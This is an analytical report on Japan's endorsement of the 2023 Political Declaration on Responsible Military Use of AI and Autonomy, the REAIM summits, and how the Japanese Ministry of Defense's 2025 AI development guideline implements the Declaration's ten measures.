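# Japan and the responsible military use of AI: the 2023 Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

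## How Japan came to endorse the Declaration

On 13 November 2023 Japan publicly endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration), a two-page text developed by the United States on how armed forces should build and use AI. Japan's permanent representative to the United Nations, Ishikane Kimihiro, said in a speech at a meeting hosted by Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, that Japan "fully endorses this Declaration" (Ishikane, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*). Japan did not have to ratify the Declaration because it is not a treaty.

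The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), issued for Vice President Kamala Harris's trip to London, lists Japan among 31 countries that had joined the United States in endorsing the Declaration by 1 November. The more important date is 13 November, when Japan gave its reasons for endorsing the Declaration and the United States began work on implementing it.

### Military AI, autonomy and the law of war

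The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines AI loosely as a machine's ability to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions and generating recommendations. In an armed force, this covers far more than weapons. A commentary of the same title by a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the text and a US Army legal adviser (Steene and Jenks, 2023) lists payroll, accounting, recruitment, promotions, the merging of intelligence data, and decision support systems, which help commanders to choose a course of action.

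In *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, the Japanese lawyer 有本 (Arimoto, 2025) sorts these uses into office administration, support for operations (intelligence analysis, planning, command and control) and systems for combat itself. The Declaration's ten measures apply to all three, from a tool that screens officers for promotion to a system that steers a missile. This breadth helps to explain why the word "appropriate" appears in the measures so often. Steene and Jenks read it as calling for stricter testing and safeguards where a failure would do more harm.

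Autonomy is distinct from AI. The Declaration treats it as a spectrum and ties it to a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. Arimoto describes the usual points along that spectrum. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each action before the machine takes it, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody intervenes. Software that recommends a target to an officer may use a great deal of AI but have very little autonomy.

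International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already governs the use of any technology in war. It requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before and during an attack. AI could help forces meet these obligations by giving commanders better information, but it could also put civilians at greater risk, for instance by classifying them as lawful targets.

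Before the Declaration appeared, diplomats had spent years discussing one part of military AI, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are, roughly, weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that governments were still divided in 2024 over how to describe the human role, which systems to include and whether the definition should contain the word "lethal".

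These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. They began informally in 2014 and moved in 2017 to a Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group). In 2019 the group produced guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block agreement. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of states want a binding instrument on LAWS, and the United States is among those opposed.

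The Declaration belongs to the softer, American approach. Steene and Jenks state that it neither changes endorsing states' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. A government would break no law by ignoring it, and it provides for no inspectors or penalties. However, endorsing states declare that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they are doing so. This is a political promise that other governments, legislators and the public can compare with each state's record. Japan's duties under international humanitarian law apply regardless of the Declaration.

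### From The Hague to the November text

Jenkins launched the first version of the Declaration on 16 February 2023, at the close of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a two-day conference in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summit series. The Declaration was a US initiative, separate from the summit's own outcome document, the Call to Action.

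The Declaration's content was also American. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the Declaration as an attempt to internationalise principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on unintended bias to a Pentagon ethical principle and note that it closely resembles NATO's wording. The United States had announced no endorsers by the time the journal's note went to press. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024), an analysis by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the lack of endorsers the draft's main failing.

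Negotiation with other governments then changed the text. The February version had 12 practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* sets out in full, and the November version has ten measures, lettered A to J. Laying the two side by side accounts for the difference. Ten of the practices survive in reworded form, the clause on nuclear weapons is gone, and the practice on continued discussions has moved out of the numbered list into the closing commitments. (Depp writes that the revision abandoned the pledge of further talks. The final text still contains it.) The main changes were these:

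| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement in decisions on their use | No mention |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them (A); release "appropriate information" on implementation (closing commitments) |
| Civilians | No separate provision | Consider using AI to improve their protection (B) |
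| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care", without that phrase (E) |
| Development records | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own relevant defense personnel (F) |
| Training | Understand what the system can and cannot do | Adds the risk of automation bias, the habit of over-trusting a machine (G) |
| Shutting down a faulty system | Design systems so that operators can do it | One example of an appropriate safeguard (J) |
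| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to them | No mention |

Depp considers every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor, which is a little generous. The additions on civilians and automation bias are improvements, and the text retains a role for human judgment, since under measure G users are still expected to make "context-informed judgments". But the duty to publish principles became looser, the ability to switch off a misbehaving system became an example rather than a design requirement, and the mention of exports was removed. A government that endorsed the Declaration in November therefore committed to somewhat less than it would have under the February draft.

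The nuclear clause was the most serious loss. It asked states to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made together in 2022. According to Depp, many prospective signatories did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so they do not independently confirm it. Neither work names the governments that objected or attributes any change to Japan.

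### Who joined and who stayed out

The U.S. State Department's press release of 13 November, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), names 45 endorsing states besides the United States, or 46 in all. Most are European, but the list also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Morocco, Liberia, Malawi and Libya. The total had risen to 54 by the first meeting of participating states in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and to 58 by the end of December 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun.

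China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa were absent from the November list. *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang's report in the *South China Morning Post*, cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Norway, a NATO ally, and the Philippines, also close to Washington, had still not joined in March 2024. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) reports that Israel, Ukraine and New Zealand joined later.

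When Japan joined, two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Russia, had not endorsed the Declaration. Depp's warning that if only states that already agree sign up, they write down an existing norm without changing anyone's behaviour applies here. Japan's endorsement put it on record alongside its ally the United States and most of Europe, but did not by itself restrain the forces Japan has most reason to worry about.

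### The reasons Japan gave

Ambassador Ishikane's speech is the fullest public record of why Japan joined. Ishikane began by urging caution, since AI is relatively new in the military domain, and named a shared goal of reducing its risks and strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law. The ambassador then described what Japan hopes to gain. AI can speed up the analysis of information, reduce human error, save labour and automate tasks. Used properly, Ishikane said, it could also help to protect civilians in conflicts and support peacebuilding afterwards. Ishikane mentioned applications "spanning from unmanned vehicles to data processing", so Japan was reading the Declaration as broadly as its drafters did. The stated aim is to use the technology fully while keeping the risks down.

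Ishikane was firmer on accountability, saying that states bear responsibility for how they deploy and use AI and that Japan "particularly welcomes" the Declaration's affirmation of this. The Declaration puts the point a little differently, calling for military AI to be accountable through "a responsible human chain of command and control". The two are broadly compatible, since a state answers for its armed forces and the chain of command shows who gave the order. Ishikane's passage on accountability also included a promise that Japan would promote efforts to adopt and implement AI principles in the military domain.

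Ishikane spoke about transparency in stronger terms than the Declaration does. Ishikane called it an important confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers mistrust by letting other states see what a government is doing, and described further disclosure about AI strategies, policies and military applications as "critically important". The Declaration asks only for "appropriate information" about implementation. Steene and Jenks stress that the transparency in measure F is for a state's own defense personnel and gives outsiders no right of access. Japan therefore set itself a higher standard in the speech than in the document it was endorsing, and can fairly be held to that standard.

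Ishikane also addressed the subject of the clause that negotiators had removed. He said Japan welcomed the commitment by the United States, Britain and France to maintain human control and involvement where nuclear weapons are concerned, and encouraged all other nuclear-weapon states to declare the same. He did not mention the deleted clause, but his speech shows that Japan supported its substance.

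The first of three principles was that AI should be "human-centric", raising human capabilities without controlling or dominating people. Japan was already using such language. In July 2023, state minister for foreign affairs 武井 (Takei, 2023) had told the UN Security Council in *安保理ブリーフィング会合における武井俊輔外務副大臣ステートメント* that humans can and should control AI to extend their own potential, and that its military use must be responsible, transparent and based on international law. The second principle was risk management. States should consider suitable ways to identify and assess the dangers of a weapon system at every stage of its life, and to prevent or limit them where possible. They should also train the people who use or oversee AI. Measures G, I and J contain much the same provisions.

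The third was the involvement of people outside government, above all developers and innovators. Ishikane described the Declaration as "fully aligned" with Japan's priorities, but it matches this one only loosely, since none of its ten measures mentions companies or independent researchers. The REAIM summits, which Ishikane also praised in the speech, match it more closely because they are open to both.

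Ishikane said only that the Declaration "complements and reinforces" the work of the CCW expert group on LAWS. The U.S. State Department explained the reasoning more fully in its *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), written in March of that year for a defence news site. The expert group deals with weapons and their lawful use, while the Declaration was meant to set out good practice for the rest of military AI, independently of the negotiations in Geneva. The final text adds that it is without prejudice to discussions elsewhere. Japan had its own reason to protect the Geneva talks, since in May 2023 it had joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons there.

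Campaigners for a treaty did not accept that the two tracks were so compatible. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, called the February version an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to reach one. A state can endorse the Declaration and still argue for a treaty, and Austria, which had pressed for negotiations on a binding instrument since 2018, was among the 45 states that endorsed it. But the suspicion had some basis, because the United States, the Declaration's sponsor, told reporters in the same month as its response on scope that it was not the right time to start negotiating a treaty.

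Japan's Foreign Ministry commented on 14 November, the day after the speech. According to The Japan Times, the ministry said that Japan shared the US objective of reducing the risks and uncertainties that AI brings to the military field, and welcomed efforts to strengthen compliance with international humanitarian law. The newspaper added that Tokyo had followed the initiative since its launch in February. Ishikane had gone further than the ministry, committing Japan to contribute "actively and constructively" to implementing the Declaration and to developing additional norms from it.

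## What the Declaration asks of Japan

The Ministry of Defense can carry out most of the Declaration by itself, because the ten measures concern its own rules, legal advice, contracts, training and tests. This makes the measures practical but hard for outsiders to check.

How much equipment the Declaration's measures cover depends on what counts as AI. The Declaration defines AI broadly, but in the text issued by the U.S. State Department, the endorsing states also acknowledge that people interpret AI and autonomy differently, so a government can choose a narrower definition. Japan's Ministry of Defense did so in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* of June 2025 (the 2025 guideline), which limits AI to machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data. An older target-recognition program with hand-written rules would arguably fall under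 the Declaration but not the guideline.

### Adopting the principles and checking the law (A and B)

Under measure A, states should ensure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles. Steene and Jenks read the measure as calling for work inside the defense establishment as well as political endorsement. Japan's defense ministry would have to turn the ten measures into internal rules, decide whom they bind and assign an office to apply them.

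Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep the use of military AI within international law. Austria pointed out in a submission reproduced in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Measure B is wider, since it also covers AI that is not a weapon, such as a program that ranks intelligence reports. It is also looser, because legal reviews are only one example of an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks mention training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations as others. A ministry could therefore claim to have met the wording by running a training course without any legal reviews, though this would hardly fulfil the measure's purpose.

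States should also "consider" using AI to protect civilians better than the law requires. A ministry could satisfy this by discussing the idea and then dropping it. A funded project, such as software that keeps maps of hospitals and schools up to date, would be much better evidence that the ministry took the idea seriously.

### Oversight, care and training (C, E and G)

Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Steene and Jenks offer as a model the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, with some exceptions. The Declaration does not define "high-consequence", so each ministry decides for itself which applications qualify. Japan's decision may matter more than who sits on the reviewing committee, because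 a targeting aid that the ministry classed as ordinary software would never reach the committee.

Measure E, which calls for "appropriate care" by "relevant personnel", is the vaguest of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks explain the word "relevant" by noting that different people develop, deploy and use a system. A ministry would have to write down each group's duties so that an investigator could tell after an accident who had neglected which duty.

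Under Measure G, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do and to resist automation bias. Commanders therefore need the training as much as operators do.

An example with invented numbers shows why a general warning not to trust the machine too much is inadequate. Suppose a radar station tracks 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. A detector flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless contacts, or about 50. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

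9 / (9 + 0.05 × 990) = 9 / 58.5 ≈ 15%

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% accurate, since it sorts about 950 of the 1,000 contacts correctly. An operator who knows only that figure will be inclined to believe every alarm, but about 85% of the alarms will be false, mainly because hostile contacts are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, the same detector would raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

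The "context-informed judgments" in measure G can reasonably be read as requiring the operator to know how the detector performs in the conditions of the day. Requiring a person to approve each attack would not help much if that person approved whatever the machine flagged. Useful training would include exercises in which the system is sometimes wrong and instructors record how often trainees notice. In its submission to the United Nations, Canada hoped that future resolutions would go further on automation bias and over-reliance on AI.

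### Building the system (D, F and H)

Measure H is eighth in the list but comes first in practice. Under it, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and engineers should design it for those uses. Steene and Jenks argue that the less clearly a ministry defines a system's use, the more likely the system is to produce unintended results. Japan repeated this measure almost word for word in its April 2025 submission to the United Nations (Japan's 2025 UN paper).

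Mallory Stewart, then a US assistant secretary of state, said in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that the requirement sounds very basic but is easy to get wrong. Stewart gave the civilian example of lawyers who used ChatGPT and filed briefs citing invented cases. Measure H is hard to apply to general-purpose language models because they have no single use. To comply, a ministry would probably have to approve them task by task.

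Under Measure F, the state's defense personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. If a company builds the system, the ministry has to secure that access in the contract, because the company may later refuse it on grounds of commercial secrecy.

Measure D calls for "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". The words "minimize" and "unintended" are deliberate because, as Steene and Jenks note, an armed force may want promotion software to favour linguists or air-defense specialists, and nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. The stakes are higher in targeting. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), a University of Maryland research centre's account of a meeting of endorsing states, describes bias as a recurring theme there, including the danger that biased data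 could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants. A ministry would have to check that its training data resemble the places and people the system will encounter. For example, a ship detector trained on data from the open ocean might do badly among fishing boats near a coast.

### Testing and shutting down (I and J)

Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" and continue throughout a system's life. If the system keeps learning after deployment, the ministry should monitor whether the changes have weakened critical safety features. The ministry would therefore need money and staff for retesting as well as acceptance tests. The measure covers testing only within the system's defined uses, so a commander who used a surveillance tool for targeting would do so without the assurance that testing provides.

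Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The safeguard may itself be automatic, like the monitoring systems Steene and Jenks cite, which destroy a faulty space rocket faster than a human controller could react. An off switch at headquarters would not work on a drone that has lost radio contact, so the designers would need another safeguard, perhaps a time limit or a boundary fixed before launch.

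The Declaration does not list the evidence that would show compliance. An outsider could reasonably look for the following:

| Measure | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | A published policy that binds the whole ministry and names a responsible office |
| B. Legal steps, civilian protection | The review procedure, the number of reviews, and projects changed or stopped as a result |
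| C. Senior oversight | The criteria for "high-consequence" systems and the rank of the officials who decide |
| D. Unintended bias | Summaries of bias tests, including the conditions in which a system did worse |
| E. Appropriate care | Written duties for developers, commanders and operators |
| F. Auditable records | Standard contract terms on access to data and design records, and signs that auditors use them |
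| G. Training | Course content, numbers trained, and results of exercises with deliberately wrong outputs |
| H. Defined uses | A stated purpose for each type of system, and the uses it excludes |
| I. Testing | Test standards, the testers' independence, and rules for retesting after updates |
| J. Safeguards | A design requirement for shutdown or another fallback, and reports of faults |

Military secrecy would justify withholding some of this, such as a detector's exact error rates, but it is a poor reason to withhold the outline of a review procedure or the number of people who have taken a course.

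### The six pledges

The measures set out what states "should" do. After them comes a list of what the endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI;
- make their commitment public and release appropriate information about implementation;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
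- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones that they find appropriate;
- engage the rest of the international community to promote the measures, including in other forums, without prejudice to talks already under way there.

"Should" expresses a shared view of good practice, which a government could agree with and do nothing about. The pledge to implement the measures commits governments to act, politically if not legally. Japan's Ministry of Defense appears to read it this way. In the provisional English translation of its guideline, the ministry describes the Declaration as not legally binding but states that endorsing countries "are required to implement" the measures. Japan would therefore find it hard to argue later that measures A to J were only aspirations.

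Japan made its commitment public with one speech. It also promised to keep releasing information on implementation, but this promise is weaker than it looks because the Declaration sets no date, format or minimum content and lets each government judge what is "appropriate".

In its 2025 paper, as reproduced by the United Nations, Japan "strongly supports" the Declaration and expects more countries to join. This counts as promoting the Declaration to other states, though it takes little effort.

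### What the text leaves out, and the dispute over it

The Declaration has no means of enforcement, sets no deadlines for its measures and bans no weapons. It also does not require a person to approve each attack. A state could field a lethal autonomous weapon and still meet all ten measures if it took the legal, training, testing and other steps they call for. The Declaration relies on the chain of command and the judgment of trained users to maintain human responsibility. Japan's policy is stricter because its 2025 guideline rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human involvement.

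Critics think this is too little. Campaigners want binding rules, but Washington resists them, and according to Breaking Defense, US allies, Russia and China would also like to keep some leeway. In its submission to the United Nations, Mexico warned that, without clear legal frameworks, nobody should take the word "responsible" as tacit acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. The same UN report records a concern that initiatives such as the Declaration could fragment the debate and ignore the views of states outside them, which include China and Russia.

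Supporters have several replies. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "still only a first step". Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that its point was state practice and helping governments meet the standards. Stewart thought it useful for officials to discuss their difficulties privately with other governments. Lithuania, another endorsing state, argued in its UN submission against excessive restrictions on military AI, especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept any. Japan similarly warns in its paper that discussions which treat specific AI technologies as a problem could discourage civilian innovation.

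Lithuania explains why a government might prefer modest rules, but concedes the critics' point about rivals who accept none. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers a better defence. It credits the Declaration and the REAIM summits with raising international attention and moving the debate beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems, though neither is universal. The UN General Assembly did take up the wider subject in 2024, in a resolution that passed by 159 votes to 2, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Mortelmans's reply is harder to accept without seeing what the endorsing states did next.

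### The follow-up meetings and the Declaration today

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM, which co-hosted it, counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense, 46 of the governments had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups to spend a year on the details:

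| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States, Bahrain | H, I, J |
| Accountability | Canada, Portugal | E, F, G |
| Oversight | Austria, later with Germany | B, C, D |

The full group was to meet again in 2025. In October 2024, the Declaration's supporters presented it at a UN side event, which UN Web TV recorded. Austria said in its April 2025 submission to the UN that it and Germany had been helping states share good practice through the oversight group.

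Japan's role in the plenary and working groups is unclear. It led none of the groups. CISSM names South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands among the "numerous states" that briefed the plenary on their own policies. Neither CISSM nor Breaking Defense mentions Japan, so their accounts do not establish whether it attended, spoke or joined a working group. Japan's 2025 UN paper discusses the Declaration but does not describe a role either. One possible sign of participation is that the Japanese ministry's 2025 guideline uses worked examples from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of tools for assessing AI that US officials presented at the plenary. But the toolkit had been public since November 2023, so the ministry could have found it without taking part.

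The process seems to have ended soon afterwards. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026, reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The 2026 follow-up to Palayer and Bruun's yearbook chapter, which reviews 2025's diplomacy in detail, records no meeting of the endorsing states that year.

Two official US statements are consistent with this, as neither mentions the Declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a UN committee on 27 October, describes the country as setting the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejects global governance of the technology. The United States' *Explanation of vote*, on its opposition to that year's UN resolution on military AI, cites the Pentagon's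 early policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. It also welcomes engagement with other countries outside the UN, of which the Declaration would have been the obvious example.

The shift continued with the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In February, the United States declined to endorse the outcome document of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, as reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Neither is a formal withdrawal from the Declaration, but these documents give no sign that Washington still promotes it.

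Japan continued to cite the Declaration after the change of administration in Washington, in its UN paper of April 2025 and in the June guideline. The text does not make any state's pledges depend on American leadership or give the United States the sole right to call a meeting. If no state convenes meetings, Japan will struggle to keep its pledge to continue discussions, but it can still implement the measures at home and publish what it has done.

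## How the Ministry of Defense has put the Declaration into practice

The Ministry of Defense has carried out the Declaration mainly through rules for developing equipment. It has published much less about how the armed forces should use AI.

The rules grew out of the ministry's first AI strategy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), issued that July, eight months after Japan endorsed the Declaration. The ministry said it wanted more AI because warfare was changing and because Japan's shrinking population meant that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, had to use their people more efficiently. It chose to focus on seven areas: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analysing information, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work.

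According to the strategy, AI supports human judgment in all seven areas, and people must remain involved. This still allows AI to influence decisions considerably. In command and control, for instance, the ministry wants AI to improve targeting and present commanders with possible courses of action. The ministry also warned that AI performs poorly in situations without precedent, and that people must identify a problem before asking whether AI can help.

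The ministry promised to write a research and development guideline to put Japan's commitments into practice. It counted among these the Declaration and Japan's statement that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ministry also promised to keep considering measures to ensure "responsible use" throughout a system's life, including its introduction and operation. It published the guideline within a year but does not appear to have published comparable rules for operation.

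### How the 2025 guideline works

Nakatani, then defense minister, announced the guideline on 6 June 2025. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the guideline was meant to manage risk across the ministry's development programs and to let companies know what to expect if they take part. He hoped this predictability would lead to more AI in defense equipment.

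The guideline reprints measures A to J as the steps endorsing states are to implement. It then sets out a procedure for projects between the concept stage and the end of development. The ministry applies it mainly to prototypes (the Japanese original says "in principle").

The first step is to determine whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system to which the equipment belongs. If it does not, the project is "low-risk", and the office running it checks its own work at ordinary progress meetings. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review. A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and goes on to a technical review.

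The legal and policy review takes place before the project starts. The reviewers, who include legal experts and the responsible offices, sit in a meeting that takes overall decisions on AI-equipped systems, and they question the project office. They apply two requirements:

- **A-1, lawful use.** The concept must allow forces to comply with international humanitarian law, including its ban on unnecessary suffering, as well as with other international law and Japanese law.
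- **A-2, human involvement.** The project must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement.

If the reviewers find a project ineligible, the ministry cancels it at that point.

A-2 comes from a paper on LAWS that Japan sent to the United Nations in May 2024, after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on the subject. In the paper, Japan promised not to develop or operate weapons whose use international or domestic law forbids. It also argued that no country should develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, because they could have unacceptable consequences. The ministry reasoned that its own projects had to be consistent with what Japan was telling other states, so it made this consistency a condition for starting a project. It also cites "unacceptable consequences" as the reason for cancelling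 a project that fails to meet the condition.

The ministry describes A-1 as a legal requirement and A-2 as Japan's current policy. If international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should follow, the ministry will consider revising A-2, which could become stricter or looser.

A-2 is also narrower than it looks. The word "completely" could allow a weapon that chooses its own targets after a commander has launched it into a chosen area. The review criteria help a little, since reviewers check whether an "appropriate level of human judgment" can intervene and whether the weapon stays within a responsible chain of command, but the ministry does not define "appropriate". Because A-2 concerns lethal force, a robot that destroyed only enemy robots might fall outside it, though it would still have to satisfy A-1.

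### The technical review

In the technical review, ministry personnel with AI expertise question the project office and, when they think it necessary, consult outside experts. They do this at several milestones, including before the project starts and before design approval, testing and operation. They check that the prototype will still satisfy A-1 and A-2 in real use.

An appendix gives examples of tools for the job, all of them from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit:

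| Requirement | What the reviewers ask, in brief | Example from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| B-1. Human responsibility | Can the operator intervene at the right time? Are the roles of person and machine clear? | None |
| B-2. Operator's understanding | Can operators learn the system's limits? What prevents over-reliance? | A nine-question test of how much people trust a system |
| B-3. Fairness | Does bias stay within an acceptable level? | Software that compares performance across subsets of data |
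| B-4. Verifiability and transparency | Can someone check the data, methods and algorithms later? Who is accountable? | Standard record sheets for datasets and models |
| B-5. Reliability and validity | Do the tests use varied measures and realistic data? Is the system secure? | Simulated attacks on the AI |
| B-6. Safety | Does a safety mechanism reduce the risk of serious failure? | Software that detects abnormal data |
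| B-7. Law | What keeps operation within international law, domestic law and internal rules? | None |

Some of these tools do not suit the ministry's needs well. A trust questionnaire can show that operators trust a machine, but not whether that trust is justified. One of the fairness tools looks for links between a model's predictions and attributes such as race and gender, which would suit recruitment software better than a ship detector. Software that detects abnormal data can raise an alarm, but a person or another system has to stop the weapon. The ministry offers the appendix only as reference information, so a project office could choose better tools.

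The larger weakness is that the ministry does not specify what happens when a project fails the technical review. Its guideline provides for cancellation only after the legal and policy review. A faulty prototype presumably goes back for redesign, but the ministry leaves the details of the review procedures to separate rules.

### Two hypothetical projects

Suppose the ministry plans an armed uncrewed vessel to patrol a strait. Its AI compares radar and camera data, picks out ships that look like landing craft and recommends one as a target to an officer ashore, who decides whether to fire a missile.

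The recommendation affects a destructive function, so the project needs a legal and policy review before it starts. Under A-1, the reviewers would ask how the system tells a landing craft from a ferry, how the officer would judge the danger to nearby civilians, and whether anyone could call off an attack at a late stage. The officer's decision should satisfy A-2 if the officer has enough time and information to make a real judgment. If the concept passed, the vessel would become a high-risk project. The technical reviewers might then ask for tests in fog, under radio jamming and among civilian shipping.

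The same vessel could be designed so that, if it loses its radio link, it attacks any ship in its patrol area that the AI classifies as a landing craft. A lenient panel could accept this because a commander chose the area and launched the vessel. A stricter panel would reject it because nobody could judge the particular target or stop the attack, and the ministry would then cancel the project. The stricter reading fits the review criteria better, but the text does not settle the matter. A vessel that held its fire and returned to port after losing the link would avoid the problem.

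A driverless supply truck would go through a much shorter process. Its AI steers around obstacles and controls no weapon, so the truck would count as low-risk and skip both reviews. The project office would check its own work against B-1 to B-7. The "low-risk" label reflects the ministry's concern with autonomous weapons, and a truck with that label could still run over a pedestrian.

The truck's classification could also change. The Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) includes a drawing of networked uncrewed ground vehicles, some carrying supplies or patients and others destroying enemy vehicles. If the truck's camera began identifying targets for an armed vehicle, its output would affect a destructive function and the project would need a legal and policy review. A software update alone might create that link, but the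 guideline has no explicit rule for reclassifying a project.

The same document lists a real combat support vessel, under development from fiscal 2024 to 2030. That project and the ministry's work on AI for uncrewed aircraft, which dates from fiscal 2022, both began before the guideline existed, so neither could have gone through its review before starting. For projects already under way, the ministry promises only to consider responding case by case, taking their progress into account.

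### How the guideline compares with measures A to J

The ministry reprints the ten measures but does not match them one by one to its own requirements. It compares B-1 to B-7 with other countries' ethical principles for military AI instead. The pairings and judgments below are therefore an interpretation, not the ministry's own account:

| Measure | Closest part of the guideline | How well it fits |
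|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | The guideline as a whole | Partly; it covers development only |
| B. Legal steps, civilian protection | A-1 and B-7 | Well for weapons, but low-risk projects skip the legal review and nothing asks whether AI could protect civilians better |
| C. Senior oversight | The legal and policy review meeting | Unclear; the text does not give the reviewers' rank |
| D. Unintended bias | B-3 | Closely |
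| E. Appropriate care | B-1 | Partly; it concentrates on operators |
| F. Auditable records | B-4 | Closely, if companies cooperate |
| G. Training | B-2 | Partly; it deals with design and does not require a course |
| H. Defined uses | The review of planned functions and uses, and B-1 | Fairly closely |
| I. Testing | B-5 | Partly; it sets no procedure for retesting after deployment |
| J. Safeguards | B-6 | Partly; it requires a safety mechanism but not a means of shutting the system down |

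The ministry's 2024 strategy covers some of what is missing. It describes basic, intermediate and practical AI courses for personnel, which count towards measure G. But the courses are general, and the strategy does not require training on the limits of each system.

On measure I, the Japanese original may contain a trace of a stricter draft. Its appendix quotes a question under B-5 about the effects of retraining an AI system during operation, but the review criteria contain no such question. The English translation of the appendix quotes the criteria as they stand. Perhaps the ministry dropped the question late in drafting and forgot to correct the Japanese appendix. The question would have helped with the Declaration's demand that states monitor systems that keep learning.

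### What the guideline does not cover

The most important gap is that the guideline does not cover how systems are used. The Declaration covers the whole life of a system, but the guideline stops at the end of development, when the project office hands over risk management to the units that will operate the equipment. Reviewers do consider how the system will be operated, and the ministry recommends involving future users early. But the guideline does not specify when a commander should stop using a system that has started to make mistakes.

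Nakatani acknowledged that development is only one of many settings in which the ministry uses AI. Starting with development is sensible, because designers can build in controls that would be hard to add later, but that does not justify leaving out the rest, especially since the ministry had committed in 2024 to look at the whole life cycle.

The limit to prototypes is also a problem when the ministry buys a finished AI product, because there may be no Japanese development project to review. The seller may have tested the product thoroughly, but the guideline would not require ministry officials to ask the seller the questions in A-1 to B-7.

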